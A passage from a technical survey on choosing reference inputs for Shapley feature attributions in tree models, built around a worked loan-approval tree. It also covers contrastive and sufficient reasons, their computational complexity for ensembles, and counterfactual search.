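$$r_j(p)=\begin{cases}Q_j(p)&\text{if raising feature } j\text{ raises the score}\\Q_j(1-p)&\text{if raising it lowers the score}\end{cases}$$

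At $p=0$, every feature has its least favourable value, and at $p=1$ its most favourable. If the score changes continuously, it must pass through the neutral value somewhere in between. If a lender had such a model and its score was neutral at $p=0.6$, the reference would have an income at the 60th percentile, debt at the 40th and time in the job at the 60th.

This works directly for a network with a single layer. For deeper networks, Izzo and colleagues repeat the search backwards through the layers, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

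Izzo and colleagues tested the method on 100 synthetic datasets and on data about credit card defaults. In one test, they replaced an input's features with reference values and measured the network's confidence. Only the neutral reference made confidence fall steadily to zero on both kinds of data. Reaching zero is guaranteed, however, because an input with every feature replaced has the neutral score. In another test, they removed the features with the largest credits, retrained the network, and measured how much accuracy it lost. References drawn from the data did best on the synthetic datasets, and the neutral reference did best on the credit card data. Izzo and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of reference rank features equally well. The reason to prefer the neutral reference is therefore what its credits mean.

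The method doesn't carry over to trees, because their scores change in jumps. For example, no applicant can score exactly 0.5 in the loan tree. An ensemble has many more possible scores, but still might not produce the one at the threshold. Trees also don't always have a favourable direction for each feature. For an applicant with high debt and a long time in the job, raising income above 40 lowers the score from 0.6 to 0.3.

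A practical substitute is the real input whose score is closest to the threshold. In the loan tree, this could be any of the 20 training applicants who score 0.6. They are in the same leaf as B, and using any of them as the reference gives the same credits.

### Inputs with the typical prediction

Someone may ask why a prediction is unusually high or low without having a decision in mind. For this question, *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, 2026) recommends using observed inputs whose predictions are close to the model's average prediction, $f_0$. The ideal background is the distribution of inputs $X$ given that $f(X)=f_0$. In practice, the method takes a fixed number of inputs with predictions near $f_0$ and shifts the range until their average prediction is as close to $f_0$ as possible.

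The whole dataset also has an average prediction of $f_0$, but many of its inputs have predictions far above or below $f_0$. Hentschel argues that each reference should be a real observation and typical on its own.

A small regression shows how this differs from other choices. The model is $f(x)=(x_1-1)^2+x_2$, and its two features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Its average prediction is 2, but its prediction for the mean input (0, 0) is 1. Hentschel averaged the credits over a large set of inputs.

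| Reference | Average prediction of the references | Average credit for $x_1$ | Average credit for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| mean input | 1.00 | +1.07 | 0.00 |
| one constructed point with a prediction of 2 | 2.00 | +1.68 | −1.62 |
| random sample of 100 inputs | 2.17 | −0.15 | +0.04 |
| 101 observed inputs with predictions near 2 | 2.00 | +0.62 | −0.56 |

Comparing with the mean input explains the wrong difference in predictions, because it makes predictions look about 1 too high on average. The constructed point, chosen following Izzo and colleagues, has the right prediction but lies far from most of the data. Its arbitrary location leads to large credits with opposite signs.

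Hentschel's references have an average $x_2$ of about 0.56, although the average in the data is 0. This is because a typical input has $x_1$ near 0, which contributes 1 to the prediction, so it needs an $x_2$ near 1 to reach 2. Consider the input (0, 0), whose prediction is 1 below the average. With all the data as references, $x_1$ gets −1 and $x_2$ gets 0. With Hentschel's references, $x_1$ gets −0.44 and $x_2$ gets −0.56, even though the input's $x_2$ is exactly average. Both sets of credits add up to −1. The second set is a correct comparison with inputs that have a prediction of 2, but a reader could easily conclude, mistakenly, that this input's $x_2$ is low for the population.

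The average prediction may also be less typical than it sounds. In this example, about 62% of inputs have a prediction below 2, because a few very high predictions raise the average.

In the loan tree, no one scores the average of 0.48. The closest training applicants are the 20 who score 0.6 and the 20 who score 0.3. A background set of 15 applicants who score 0.6 and 10 who score 0.3 has the right average, but debt gets no credit against it. The applicants who score 0.3 have high debt, like the rejected applicant, and no hybrid with those who score 0.6 reaches the debt test. Debt gets credit only against the 30 applicants with high incomes and low debt, and the method excludes them.

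Hentschel acknowledges that few observations may lie near the average prediction, and that the hybrids may still be unrealistic. An advantage of Hentschel's set is that its selection involves no chance, so it gives the same explanation every time. In a test with images of handwritten digits, explanations based on different random sets of 100 images shared about 92% of their ten most important pixels. But an all-black reference image also gives the same explanation every time, so repeatability alone doesn't show that a reference is good.

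### A group that the question names

Merrick and Taly want the person who asks for an explanation to choose the references. In their framework, "formulate, approximate, explain", the analyst first formulates a contrastive question that names a relevant group, then approximates the credits against members of that group, and finally summarises them without hiding important differences. For example, if grading software gives a student's work a B+, the analyst would compare it with work that received an A−, the next grade up, instead of with all submitted work.

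Their example of a rejected Lending Club borrower, described earlier, shows the difference this makes. The borrower's risk score was 0.28, and the lender was assumed to accept the safest 15% of applications.

| | All applicants | Accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk score | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Gap to explain | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Credit for recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Credit for address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
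| Credit for debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit for credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Credit for income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Recently opened accounts still get the largest share of the gap, but that share falls from about 70% to just under half. Most of the extra gap goes to the last three features in the table. About 85% of the applicants in that comparison would also have been rejected, so the comparison mostly shows how this borrower differs from other rejected borrowers.

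The same effect occurs in the loan tree. Debt's credit doubles from −0.09 to −0.18 when the references are only the approved applicants instead of all applicants, because the rejected applicants contribute nothing to it.

Merrick and Taly also show what can happen when references are chosen without checking whether they are relevant. Some methods draw each reference value uniformly from the feature's whole range. This has some appeal because it stops common values from losing credit just for being common. Suppose a hiring model recommends only men who are good at lifting. With the applicants from their earlier hiring example as references, a recommended man gets 0.05 for being male and 0.45 for lifting, because 90% of the applicants are men. With uniform references, each feature gets 0.375, which matches their equal roles in the rule.

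Uniform references gave a strange result on real data when Merrick and Taly used them to explain the low score of the well-educated person from their income example. Capital gain received a credit of −0.79, compared with −0.03 when all the data served as references, and no other feature received more than 0.04 in either direction. This person had no capital gain. But a value drawn uniformly from a wide range is almost never exactly zero, so nearly every reference had a capital gain, usually a large one. The model gives such people very high scores, and the average score of the references was 0.82. The explanation therefore mostly showed that the person lacked a large capital gain, which doesn't distinguish them from most people in the data.

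Naming a group narrows the choice of references but may not settle it. "Approved applicants" includes A, B and C, who each lead to a different explanation when used as the reference, so the average explanation depends on how many applicants of each kind the lender has approved. The person who chooses the group can also pick one that produces the explanation they want. *RelShap* (2026) cites an attack called Fool SHAP, in which manipulated background data substantially distort the explanations.

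### Normal traffic as a reference for attacks

In network intrusion detection, the obvious reference is normal traffic, because an analyst who investigates an alarm wants to know how the suspicious traffic differs from normal traffic. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) therefore used harmless records from the training data as the background set. They did this for random forests, XGBoost models and neural networks on four datasets.

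The references are real, but combining them with the explained record can break the rules of network traffic. Some flags exist only in TCP, one of the protocols for sending data. If the explained record uses TCP and the reference doesn't, a hybrid of the two may have TCP flags but a different protocol. When using a general-purpose version of SHAP, El-Mahmoud and colleagues repaired such hybrids before scoring them, for example by setting the flags to zero. They passed the harmless records to TreeSHAP without repairs, probably because it calculates credits from the leaves and never creates the hybrids individually.

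The harmless records cover all the protocols in the data. If an attack uses a rare protocol, the explanation may attribute part of the output to that protocol just because most normal traffic uses another one. An analyst who wants to know how the attack differs from normal use of that protocol would need to choose references that also use it.

The new setup made little difference in one test of how well the credits predicted changes in the score when the top features were set to their averages. For neural networks, the average correlation was 0.63 with standard SHAP and 0.62 with harmless references and repairs. This is weak evidence about the choice of references, because the test replaces features with averages rather than values from normal traffic.

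El-Mahmoud and colleagues took two methods designed for neural networks and replaced the usual zero reference with the training record closest to the decision threshold. Their choice resembles the proposal of Izzo and colleagues, except that the reference is a real record.

### Comparison groups for credit denials

In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision or tell them that they can request the reasons. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the rule, describes two acceptable methods for selecting reasons from a credit score. Both select the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum for passing, and the other uses the average for all applicants.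 Lenders may use any other method that gives substantially similar results to either.

Amendments to Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists changes concerning discrimination claims, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes. These changes don't affect the choice of comparison group.

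The commentary's wording suits a scorecard, which gives each factor its own points. A tree has no separate score for each factor, so a lender would have to use something like Shapley credits instead. The reasons can then depend on which of the two groups the lender uses. Compared with the 20 applicants who only just passed, the rejected loan applicant falls short only on years in the job. In a comparison with all 100 applicants, debt gets a credit of −0.09, and income and years in the job share the remaining −0.29.

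The group of applicants who only just passed can also be defined in different ways. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* describes a simulated applicant with a recent serious delinquency who was using 53% of their available revolving credit. Delinquency contributed most to the gap between this applicant and a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed. With the same model, revolving credit use contributed most when the applicant was instead compared with passing applicants who had more similar delinquency histories and used 27% of their credit on average.

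The two reasons can both be true. References matched on delinquency differ much less from the applicant on that feature, so it explains less of the difference in output. This comparison is useful for someone who wants to know what else went wrong, but it would be misleading as the only explanation because the delinquency was a serious disadvantage.

### Testing a reference

No single reference suits every purpose, but some are clearly worse than others. We can test a reference by asking whether it matches the question, has the contrasting outcome, is realistic, and gives an answer that stays much the same under small changes.

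The reference should first match the question being asked, because a realistic reference can still be irrelevant. A rejected applicant who asks why they were not approved needs a comparison with approved applicants, while a bank employee who asks why a score is unusually low for this lender's customers needs a comparison with customers in general. Hentschel makes the same point about score levels, and recommends references near the decision boundary, rather than near the average, to explain why an input fell on one side of the boundary.

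Running the model once on each reference shows whether its outcome differs from that of the explained input. The all-zero applicant fails this test because the tree rejects that applicant too. A group of references can fail partly, as with the Lending Club references, 85% of which would also have been rejected. References with the same outcome as the explained input usually shrink the gap to be explained, and they can hide features that separate that input from the outcome the user cares about.

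A real input is the safest choice for a realistic reference. If a lender has to construct one, it should at least check that the values are consistent. For example, credit utilisation is the balance divided by the limit, so changing only one of the three creates an impossible record. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* avoids this by treating all three as one feature. Even a real reference can produce unrealistic hybrids when its values are mixed with those of the explained input, but there are fewer hybrids when the two inputs differ in fewer features.

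We can test how robust a reference is by replacing it with similar inputs that have the same outcome and checking whether the explanation changes. B is sensitive to small changes, because raising its income from 35 to 41 would give the same credits as C. A is more robust, because its explanation stays the same unless income falls by at least 20, debt rises by more than 15 percentage points, or time in the job increases by more than 3 years.

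A reference close to the decision boundary can be less reliable in another way. Nair and colleagues point out that lenders estimate the boundary from data, so its position is uncertain. An applicant who only just passed under one version of the model might fail under the next.

When the reference is a group, the equivalent test is to draw a new sample from it and see whether the leading features change. As described earlier, Hwang and colleagues found that repeated samples of 100 from the same data often changed the top features. *RelShap* treats the choice between training data and the full dataset as unimportant when the two have the same distribution, but this may be true only of large sets. A larger sample may prevent these changes, but it can't remove real differences between references such as A, B and C.

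## Can a contrast be explained without fixing a reference?

A lender can avoid choosing a reference by considering every possible applicant at once. The logic-based approach looks for the smallest sets of features whose change could alter the decision. For the rejected loan applicant, there are two such sets: years in the job alone, and income together with debt. Finding them requires only the tree, not data or a comparison group. However, the sets list features without amounts.

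### Contrastive and sufficient reasons

Let $x$ be the explained input and $d(z)$ the decision for any input $z$. Changing a set $C$ of features could alter the decision if

$$\text{there is a } z \text{ with } z_i=x_i \text{ for all } i\notin C \text{ and } d(z)\neq d(x)$$

A contrastive reason is a set with this property that loses it if we drop any feature. Similarly, a set $S$ of features fixes the decision if

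$$\text{every } z \text{ with } z_i=x_i \text{ for all } i\in S \text{ has } d(z)=d(x)$$

A sufficient reason is a set of features that fixes the decision and would no longer do so if any feature were dropped. In *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) describe sufficient reasons as answers to "Why?" and contrastive reasons as answers to "Why not?". Other researchers call these abductive and contrastive explanations.

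The loan tree has only three features, so we can check every set.

| Features | Could changing them lead to approval? | Does keeping them guarantee rejection? |
|---|---|---|
| income | no | no |
| debt | no | no |
| years | yes | no |
| income and debt | yes | no |
| income and years | yes | yes |
| debt and years | yes | yes |

The contrastive reasons are {years} and {income, debt}. The other two sets marked "yes" in the middle column contain years, which is enough alone. The sufficient reasons are {income, years} and {debt, years}.

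The applicant's path through the tree tests income and years but not debt, so it leads directly to {income, years} and doesn't show {debt, years}. But an applicant with a debt ratio of 50 and 2 years in the job scores 0.3 with a high income and 0.1 with a low one, so the lender rejects them either way.

A path can also include features that aren't needed. Audemard and colleagues give the example of a tree that recognises Cattleya orchids from four features: fragrant flowers, large flowers, one or two leaves, and sympodial growth. One plant has all four features and its path tests all of them, but fragrant flowers and sympodial growth alone guarantee the classification.

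### The duality between them

Each sufficient reason is a minimal set that shares at least one feature with every contrastive reason. For example, {income, years} shares years with {years} and income with {income, debt}, while {debt, years} shares years with {years} and debt with {income, debt}. Likewise, each contrastive reason is a minimal set that shares at least one feature with every sufficient reason. Audemard and colleagues credit this result to Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2021), in *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again*.

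Suppose we keep the values of the features in $S$ and let all others vary. The decision can change only if the features that vary include a whole contrastive reason. Keeping these values therefore guarantees the decision exactly when $S$ contains at least one feature from every contrastive reason. A sufficient reason is such a set from which no feature can be removed without losing the guarantee.

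In the orchid example, the contrastive reasons are {sympodial}, {fragrant, leaves} and {fragrant, large}. Every sufficient reason must contain sympodial growth. It must also contain either fragrant flowers, which are in both of the other sets, or both leaves and large flowers. The sufficient reasons are therefore {fragrant, sympodial} and {leaves, large, sympodial}.

### How the approved applicants fit in

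We can look for contrastive reasons among the hybrids of the rejected applicant and one approved reference. We form each hybrid by starting with the applicant's values and replacing some of them with the reference's.

With A, taking income or debt alone still leads to rejection, and taking both leads to approval, so A realises {income, debt}. With B, taking years alone leads to approval, and no combination of income and debt does, so B realises {years}. The same features received credit against A and B.

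C realises both contrastive reasons, and all three features get credit against C, although taking C's 8 years in the job would be enough for approval. The two routes to approval also interfere. If the rejected applicant took both years and income from C but kept a debt ratio of 50, the score would be only 0.3. A contrastive reason therefore guarantees that some change to its features alters the decision, but not that the decision stays altered when other features change too.

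Comparing the applicant with an approved reference cannot add a contrastive reason to this list. If we change every feature on which the two differ to the reference's value, we get the reference, who is approved, so those features must include a contrastive reason already on the list.

### Listing the reasons for a single tree

Audemard and colleagues prove that a program can list all the contrastive reasons for a single tree in polynomial time. For each leaf with the opposite decision, the program records the set of conditions on the path that the explained input fails. It then discards any set that contains another.

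The loan tree has two approving leaves. The 0.6 leaf requires an income of 40 or less and more than 5 years in the job. The applicant meets the first condition but not the second, so this leaf gives {years}. The applicant fails both conditions for the 0.9 leaf, so that leaf gives {income, debt}. Each leaf produces at most one set, so there cannot be more contrastive reasons than leaves with the opposite decision.

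Finding one sufficient reason is also easy. A program starts with all the features and tries to drop them one at a time, keeping a feature only if the decision could change without it. The result depends on the order in which the program tries them. For the loan applicant, trying to drop debt first gives {income, years}, and trying to drop income first gives {debt, years}.

But finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard, and an input can have exponentially many of them. Audemard and colleagues prove that a tree with $n$ features and $2n+1$ nodes can have $2^{(n-1)/2}$ smallest sufficient reasons for a single input.

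Because of the duality, an input can have few contrastive reasons but very many sufficient reasons. Suppose a tree has 41 features, and the contrastive reasons for an input are one feature on its own and 20 pairs, with no features in common. Each sufficient reason then consists of the single feature and one feature from each pair. The 21 contrastive reasons therefore produce $2^{20}$ sufficient reasons, more than a million, all of the same size.

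Real trees show the same difference. Audemard and colleagues trained trees without a depth limit on 90 datasets and explained up to 100 inputs for each tree. For trees trained on lending data, which averaged 2,610 tests and leaves, the median number of reasons per input was about 459 trillion for sufficient reasons and 157 for contrastive reasons. The contrastive reasons were also shorter, with a median of 3 conditions, compared with 16 for the sufficient reasons that the program found. The gap in number was much smaller on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, where the medians were 16 sufficient and 13 contrastive reasons.

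A list of 157 reasons is quick to compute but too long for most people to read. PyXAI, a Python library for explaining tree models, sorts the contrastive reasons for a single tree by size, so a user can start with the shortest.

### Conditions and features

The loan tree tests each feature against only one threshold, so we can describe a reason equally well by its features or by the conditions that would have to change. Larger trees often test a feature against several thresholds, and then the two descriptions differ. *Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees* (Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues, 2024) argues for using conditions.

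Their example is a tree that grants a loan to anyone with an income of at least 40, and to anyone with an income of at least 30 who has repaid an earlier loan. Alice has an income of 45 and has repaid a loan. If reasons are stated as feature values, the only sufficient reason for her approval is that her income is 45. If they are stated as conditions, there are two sufficient reasons. One is that her income is at least 40, and the other is that her income is at least 30 and she has repaid a loan. These two reasons cover many more applicants, so Alice can use them to predict what would happen if her income fell.

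Bob has also repaid a loan, but his income is only 20. The contrastive reason can be given as a set of features, {income}, but this doesn't tell him how much more he needs. It can also be given as the condition he failed, an income of at least 30.

Describing contrastive reasons by features can also hide some of the options. *PyXAI* (Audemard, Marquis and colleagues, 2026), a presentation about the library, uses a similar tree with income thresholds of 30 and 20. An applicant who has an income of 18 and hasn't repaid an earlier loan could get a new one by raising their income to 30, or by raising it to 20 and repaying the earlier loan. Only {income} counts as a contrastive reason, because {income, repayment} contains it, so the list omits the option that needs a smaller increase in income.

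However, a program that uses conditions has to account for how they are related. If it treated Bob's income conditions as independent, it could report that he only needs to meet "at least 40" while still failing "at least 30", which is impossible. The 2021 counts for real trees treated the conditions as independent, so some of the 157 contrastive reasons for a typical loan may be impossible too.

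The difficulty of ruling out impossible inputs depends on the connections:

- **Numerical thresholds.** Each connection involves only two conditions, such as "an income of at least 40 is also at least 30". A program can still list all the contrastive reasons for a tree in polynomial time.
- **Categories with a complete list of values.** If each feature has at least three possible values, there can be exponentially many smallest contrastive reasons.
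- **Arbitrary rules.** Finding even one contrastive reason is NP-hard, and this is true even for a tree with a single test. The program may have to solve a hard logic puzzle just to find a possible input on the other side of the test.

### What changes for ensembles

In a single tree, any leaf with the opposite decision provides an input that gets that decision. In an ensemble, no single leaf determines the outcome, so a program has to find one leaf in each tree such that some input reaches all of them and their votes add up to the other decision. Three trees of 10 leaves each give at most 1,000 combinations to check, and 100 such trees give up to $10^{100}$.

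Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, compare single trees with ensembles that take a majority or weighted vote.

| Task | Single tree | Ensemble of trees |
|---|---|---|
| check whether a set of features fixes the decision | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| find a smallest contrastive reason | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| find a smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |

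A problem is NP-complete if it is NP-hard and a proposed solution is easy to check. To check that changing certain features could alter an ensemble's decision, a program only needs to run the ensemble on one changed input. Showing that a set of features fixes the decision, however, requires a guarantee about all inputs. This task is coNP-complete. A single input can refute the guarantee but cannot prove it. Researchers believe $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problems are harder still, because a program has to search for a set and also prove a guarantee about it.

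These tasks remain hard even when every tree in the ensemble is very small. Bassan and colleagues show that several kinds of explanation can be computed in polynomial time when the ensemble has few trees, which fits the count of combinations above. By contrast, an ensemble of two linear models is already hard to explain.

General-purpose logic solvers can often solve hard problems in practice. For a random forest, PyXAI expresses the search for a smallest contrastive reason as a partial MaxSAT problem. The solver must satisfy the hard constraints, which describe inputs that receive the opposite decision, while satisfying as many soft constraints as it can. Each soft constraint keeps one of the explained input's own values. The values that the solver changes form a smallest contrastive reason.

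The 2026 presentation illustrates this with three trees that vote on an input whose four yes-or-no features are all "yes". All three vote for the positive class. Changing only the fourth feature to "no" makes two of them vote for the negative class, so the solver can keep the other three values, and the fourth is the contrastive reason.

For forests, PyXAI computes only contrastive reasons of the smallest size, according to its documentation. Takemura, Otani and Inoue (2026), in *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming*, use a different kind of solver that can list all explanations of a given type and account for users' preferences. They tested it on 20 datasets and report that it has difficulty with large forests. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) converts the forest into a logical circuit, from which a program can list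 the reasons. The conversion worked for forests of at least 50 trees on 12 of 19 datasets.

Practitioners often use several hundred trees, so these methods may not work for their models. Credits against a fixed reference remain easy to compute at that size if the ensemble adds or averages its trees' scores.

### More than two outcomes

With three or more classes, unlike in the loan example, a change can lead to a class the user didn't ask about, so the explanation has to take the foil class into account.

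The foil trees of van der Waa and colleagues, described earlier, do this by training a new tree for each question. If the user doesn't name a foil, the method uses the second most likely class. It samples or generates other inputs, labels them with the classifier, and trains the tree to separate the foil class from all other classes, giving more weight to inputs near the one being explained.

The tree learns to recognise only the foil, so "Why A and not B?" and "Why B and not A?" lead to two different trees, and one answer may not be the reverse of the other.

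The method compares the input's leaf with the closest leaf that predicts the foil, but that leaf may cover few inputs or classify them badly. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest favouring more accurate leaves, even if this makes the explanation longer. Their method explains the new tree rather than the classifier. The two agreed well on test data, with an average F1 score of 0.93 (1 is perfect agreement). But for three of the four classifiers trained on diabetes data, the method found no difference between fact and foil for some patients, so it gave them no explanation.

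In *Why this and not that?*, Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) work with the original tree instead. For each class, they write a logical formula that is true of exactly the inputs the tree puts in that class. A solver then looks for the shortest explanation with three parts: conditions that apply only to the fact, conditions that apply only to the foil, and conditions that both share.

One test used a tree that sorts iris flowers into three species: setosa, versicolor and virginica. The tree classified one flower as versicolor. Its petals were between 2.45 and 4.75 cm long and at most 1.65 cm wide. When the user asks why it isn't virginica, the solver finds that both classifications share the length range, but the flower would be virginica if its petals were wider than 1.65 cm.

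The correct explanation depends on the foil. Shortening the petals to 2.45 cm or less would also change the classification, but to setosa, because both of the other species require longer petals. This correctly answers "Why versicolor and not something else?" but not "Why versicolor and not virginica?"

Geibinger and colleagues write that petals longer than 4.75 cm would have made the flower in their example virginica. But their own formulas still classify it as versicolor with longer petals, because it meets another condition that the tree uses for long petals.

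The same framework can compare two given cases, which does require a reference. For the rejected loan applicant and A, one of the shortest explanations is:

- **Shared:** 5 years or fewer in the job
- **Only the rejected applicant:** an income of 40 or less
- **Only A:** an income above 40 and debt of at most 35%

Years in the job gets no credit when the reference is A, but it appears here as a shared condition. The low income guarantees rejection only because the applicant is also new in the job. The rejected applicant's high debt could replace low income in this explanation without making it longer.

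The shortest explanation doesn't always describe the smallest change. Geibinger and colleagues imagine a classifier that labels any bird with a pouch under its beak a pelican. It labels a bird a seagull if the bird has no pouch, is small, and has either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet. A large white bird with a pouch, webbed feet and no grey wing is therefore labelled a pelican. Only two changes, removing the pouch and making the bird small, would change the label to seagull. But the shortest pair of reasons is "it has a pouch" and "a seagull has no pouch, is small and has a grey wing", and the second reason differs from the actual bird in three ways. The framework therefore defines finding the shortest reasons and finding the smallest change as separate problems. Most versions of these problems are $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, and the trees in the tests had at most four levels.

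### Turning the sets into scores

A user who still wants to know which features matter most can count how often each one appears in the reasons, as Audemard and colleagues do. In the loan tree, years is in both sufficient reasons, while income and debt are in one each. But counting contrastive reasons instead gives a tie, because each feature is in exactly one. The tie seems wrong, because changing years alone is enough to alter the decision, while income and debt have to change together.

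Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, combine contrastive reasons with the Shapley value. They start from the observation that keeping a set of features can rule out some of the inputs with the opposite decision, even if it doesn't rule out all of them. Let $C_1,\dots,C_k$ be the contrastive reasons and $w_j$ the number of inputs with the opposite decision that we can reach by changing the features in $C_j$. The value of keeping a set $S$ of features is

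$$v(S)=\frac1k\sum_{j:\,S\cap C_j\neq\emptyset}w_j$$

Keeping any one feature of $C_j$ rules out all $w_j$ inputs, so the features in $C_j$ share this number equally. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is therefore

$$\phi_i=\frac1k\sum_{j:\,i\in C_j}\frac{w_j}{|C_j|}$$

In a three-feature example from Huang and colleagues, the contrastive reasons are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, with 1, 4 and 2 inputs respectively. The formula gives features 1, 2 and 3 scores of 0.83, 0.50 and 1.00. Feature 3 scores highest because keeping it helps to rule out six of the seven inputs.

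Huang and colleagues also allow every contrastive reason to have a weight of 1. This breaks the tie in the loan tree.

| Score | Income | Debt | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| share of sufficient reasons that include the feature | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| share of contrastive reasons that include the feature | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shapley value with equal weights | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

For a single tree, a program can calculate these Shapley values in polynomial time because it can list all the contrastive reasons and count the inputs for each.

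Using unequal weights reintroduces a choice much like choosing a reference. Huang and colleagues' program uses proportions of inputs instead of counts, and the proportions depend on each feature's range of values. Suppose that the lender considers tenures from 0 to 40 years, debt ratios from 0 to 100 and incomes from 0 to 200, with all values equally likely. Changing only the rejected applicant's tenure would then lead to approval for 88% of the possible values, while changing income and debt would do so for 28% of the possible pairs. With these proportions as weights, tenure scores 0.44, and income and debt score 0.07 each. If the lender considered incomes only up to 50, the scores for income and debt would fall to about 0.02, even though the tree and the applicant were the same.

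## Does the largest credit show what to change?

A rejected applicant who changes only the feature with the largest credit may not raise the score. With C as the reference, that feature is debt, but if the applicant lowers the debt ratio from 50 to C's 20 and changes nothing else, the score stays at 0.1.

| Feature | Credit against C | Score after changing only this feature to C's value | Decision |
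|---|---|---|---|
| income | −0.25 | 0.3 | rejected |
| debt | −0.30 | 0.1 | rejected |
| years | −0.25 | 0.6 | approved |

More years in the job would be enough for approval, although years has a smaller credit than debt.

Each credit is an average over hybrids, some of which already have C's values for other features. Debt's credit comes entirely from hybrids with C's income of 60, so it doesn't show what changing debt alone would do for the applicant, whose income is 30.

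The effect of changing one feature alone is a single term of the Shapley formula, the one in which the feature switches last:

$$v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})$$

This is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 for debt, 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 for income and 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5 for years. With $n$ features, this term has a weight of only $1/n$. The other terms describe applicants who already have at least one of C's other values.

The same mismatch occurs in larger models. Luzio (2026), in *Leaf Values as Coordinates*, compares a rejected applicant for a home equity loan with an accepted one, using a boosted ensemble of 300 trees. In each tree, Luzio's method credits the whole difference in output to the feature at which the two applicants' paths first separate. These credits aren't Shapley values, but they also add up to the gap between the applicants. The rejected applicant had a score of 0.151 and needed 0.50, a rise of about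 1.73 in log-odds. The share of revolving credit in use received a credit of 2.26, more than the rise needed, but changing that feature alone raised the log-odds by only 1.11, which brought the score to about 0.35.

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, warn that lenders who list the features with the largest credits can give consumers "reasons without recourse". They propose scoring each feature by the probability that a person can reach the desired prediction by changing that feature alone. In the loan tree, income and debt would score zero, and only years would score above zero. These scores give better advice than the credits against C, but they omit the option of changing income and debt together. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) points out that a feature in an ensemble can have little effect alone but be decisive in combination with others.

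### Searching for a counterfactual

Searching for a counterfactual is a more direct way to find out what to change. For many other models, a program can search by following the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. A tree's score is constant between thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide the search.

For a single tree, a program can check every leaf that gives the desired decision, as it does to list contrastive reasons. Hossain, Fuad and colleagues (2026) prove in *CERBO* that, if distances add up across features, the shortest way to reach a leaf is to move each feature that fails a condition just far enough to pass. The loan applicant can reach the 0.6 leaf with slightly more than 3 extra years in the job, or the 0.9 leaf by raising income by slightly more than 10 and lowering the debt ratio by 15 points. Which leaf is closer depends on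 how the lender weighs a year against income and debt.

One option for an ensemble is to smooth the trees. *FOCUS* (Lucic, Oosterhuis and colleagues, 2019) replaces each test with an S-shaped curve centred on its threshold. The test for more than 5 years in the job could become $1/(1+e^{-(t-5)})$, which rises from 0.05 at $t=2$ years to 0.95 at 8. The program then uses the gradient of the smoothed ensemble to reduce two penalties, one for keeping the old prediction and one for distance from the explained input. The first penalty disappears once the original ensemble changes its decision. The search can miss the closest counterfactual.

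Integer programming can guarantee finding the closest input that gets the new decision. Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, use it to search for the smallest change that leads to leaves, one in each tree, whose total score gives that decision. The search is finite because all values in the interval between two neighbouring thresholds lead to the same leaves. Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, use constraint programming, a related technique that works directly with these intervals. It performed best overall on ten datasets and three types of ensemble. They note that faster, approximate methods sometimes recommend changes more than ten times as large as necessary.

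### Counterfactuals as the background set

A program can also use counterfactuals as the references for Shapley values. Albini, Long and colleagues call this Counterfactual SHAP in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2022). They argue that a rejected customer with new accounts and no mortgage learns more from being compared with accepted customers in a similar position than with average customers, many of whom own homes and have older accounts.

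Their first synthetic example has two features, A and B, and a high score means rejection. With the whole training set as the background, A gets a negative credit, as if it protected the explained input from rejection. The input's value of A is better than is typical, but this doesn't show whether improving A further would help. With nearby accepted inputs as the background, both features count towards the rejection. A counts more because the score near this input changes faster with A than with B.

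In the second example, two rejected inputs have similar credits, and A has the largest credit for both. But one input has to lower A to be accepted, and the other has to raise it. Albini and colleagues therefore add a direction for each feature, which they call the derived trend. For a background set $D$ of $K$ counterfactuals, it is

$$\tau_i=\operatorname{sign}\Bigl(\frac1K\sum_{r\in D}r_i-x_i\Bigr)$$

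The user should raise a feature if its average value in the counterfactuals is higher than its value in the explained input, and lower it if the average is lower.

For real data, the reference inputs are the 100 nearest training inputs that receive the other decision. Distance is the sum of the quantile shifts over all features, so moving from the 30th to the 50th percentile of income adds 0.2. Interventional TreeSHAP then calculates the credits against these 100 neighbours.

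### How well the credits work as advice

To test an explanation, Albini and colleagues imagine a user who follows it. The user changes only the $k$ features that contribute most to the rejection, each in the recommended direction. If $q_i(x)$ is the quantile of feature $i$, the new input $x'$ satisfies

$$q_i(x')=q_i(x)+\lambda\,u_i\,\tau_i$$

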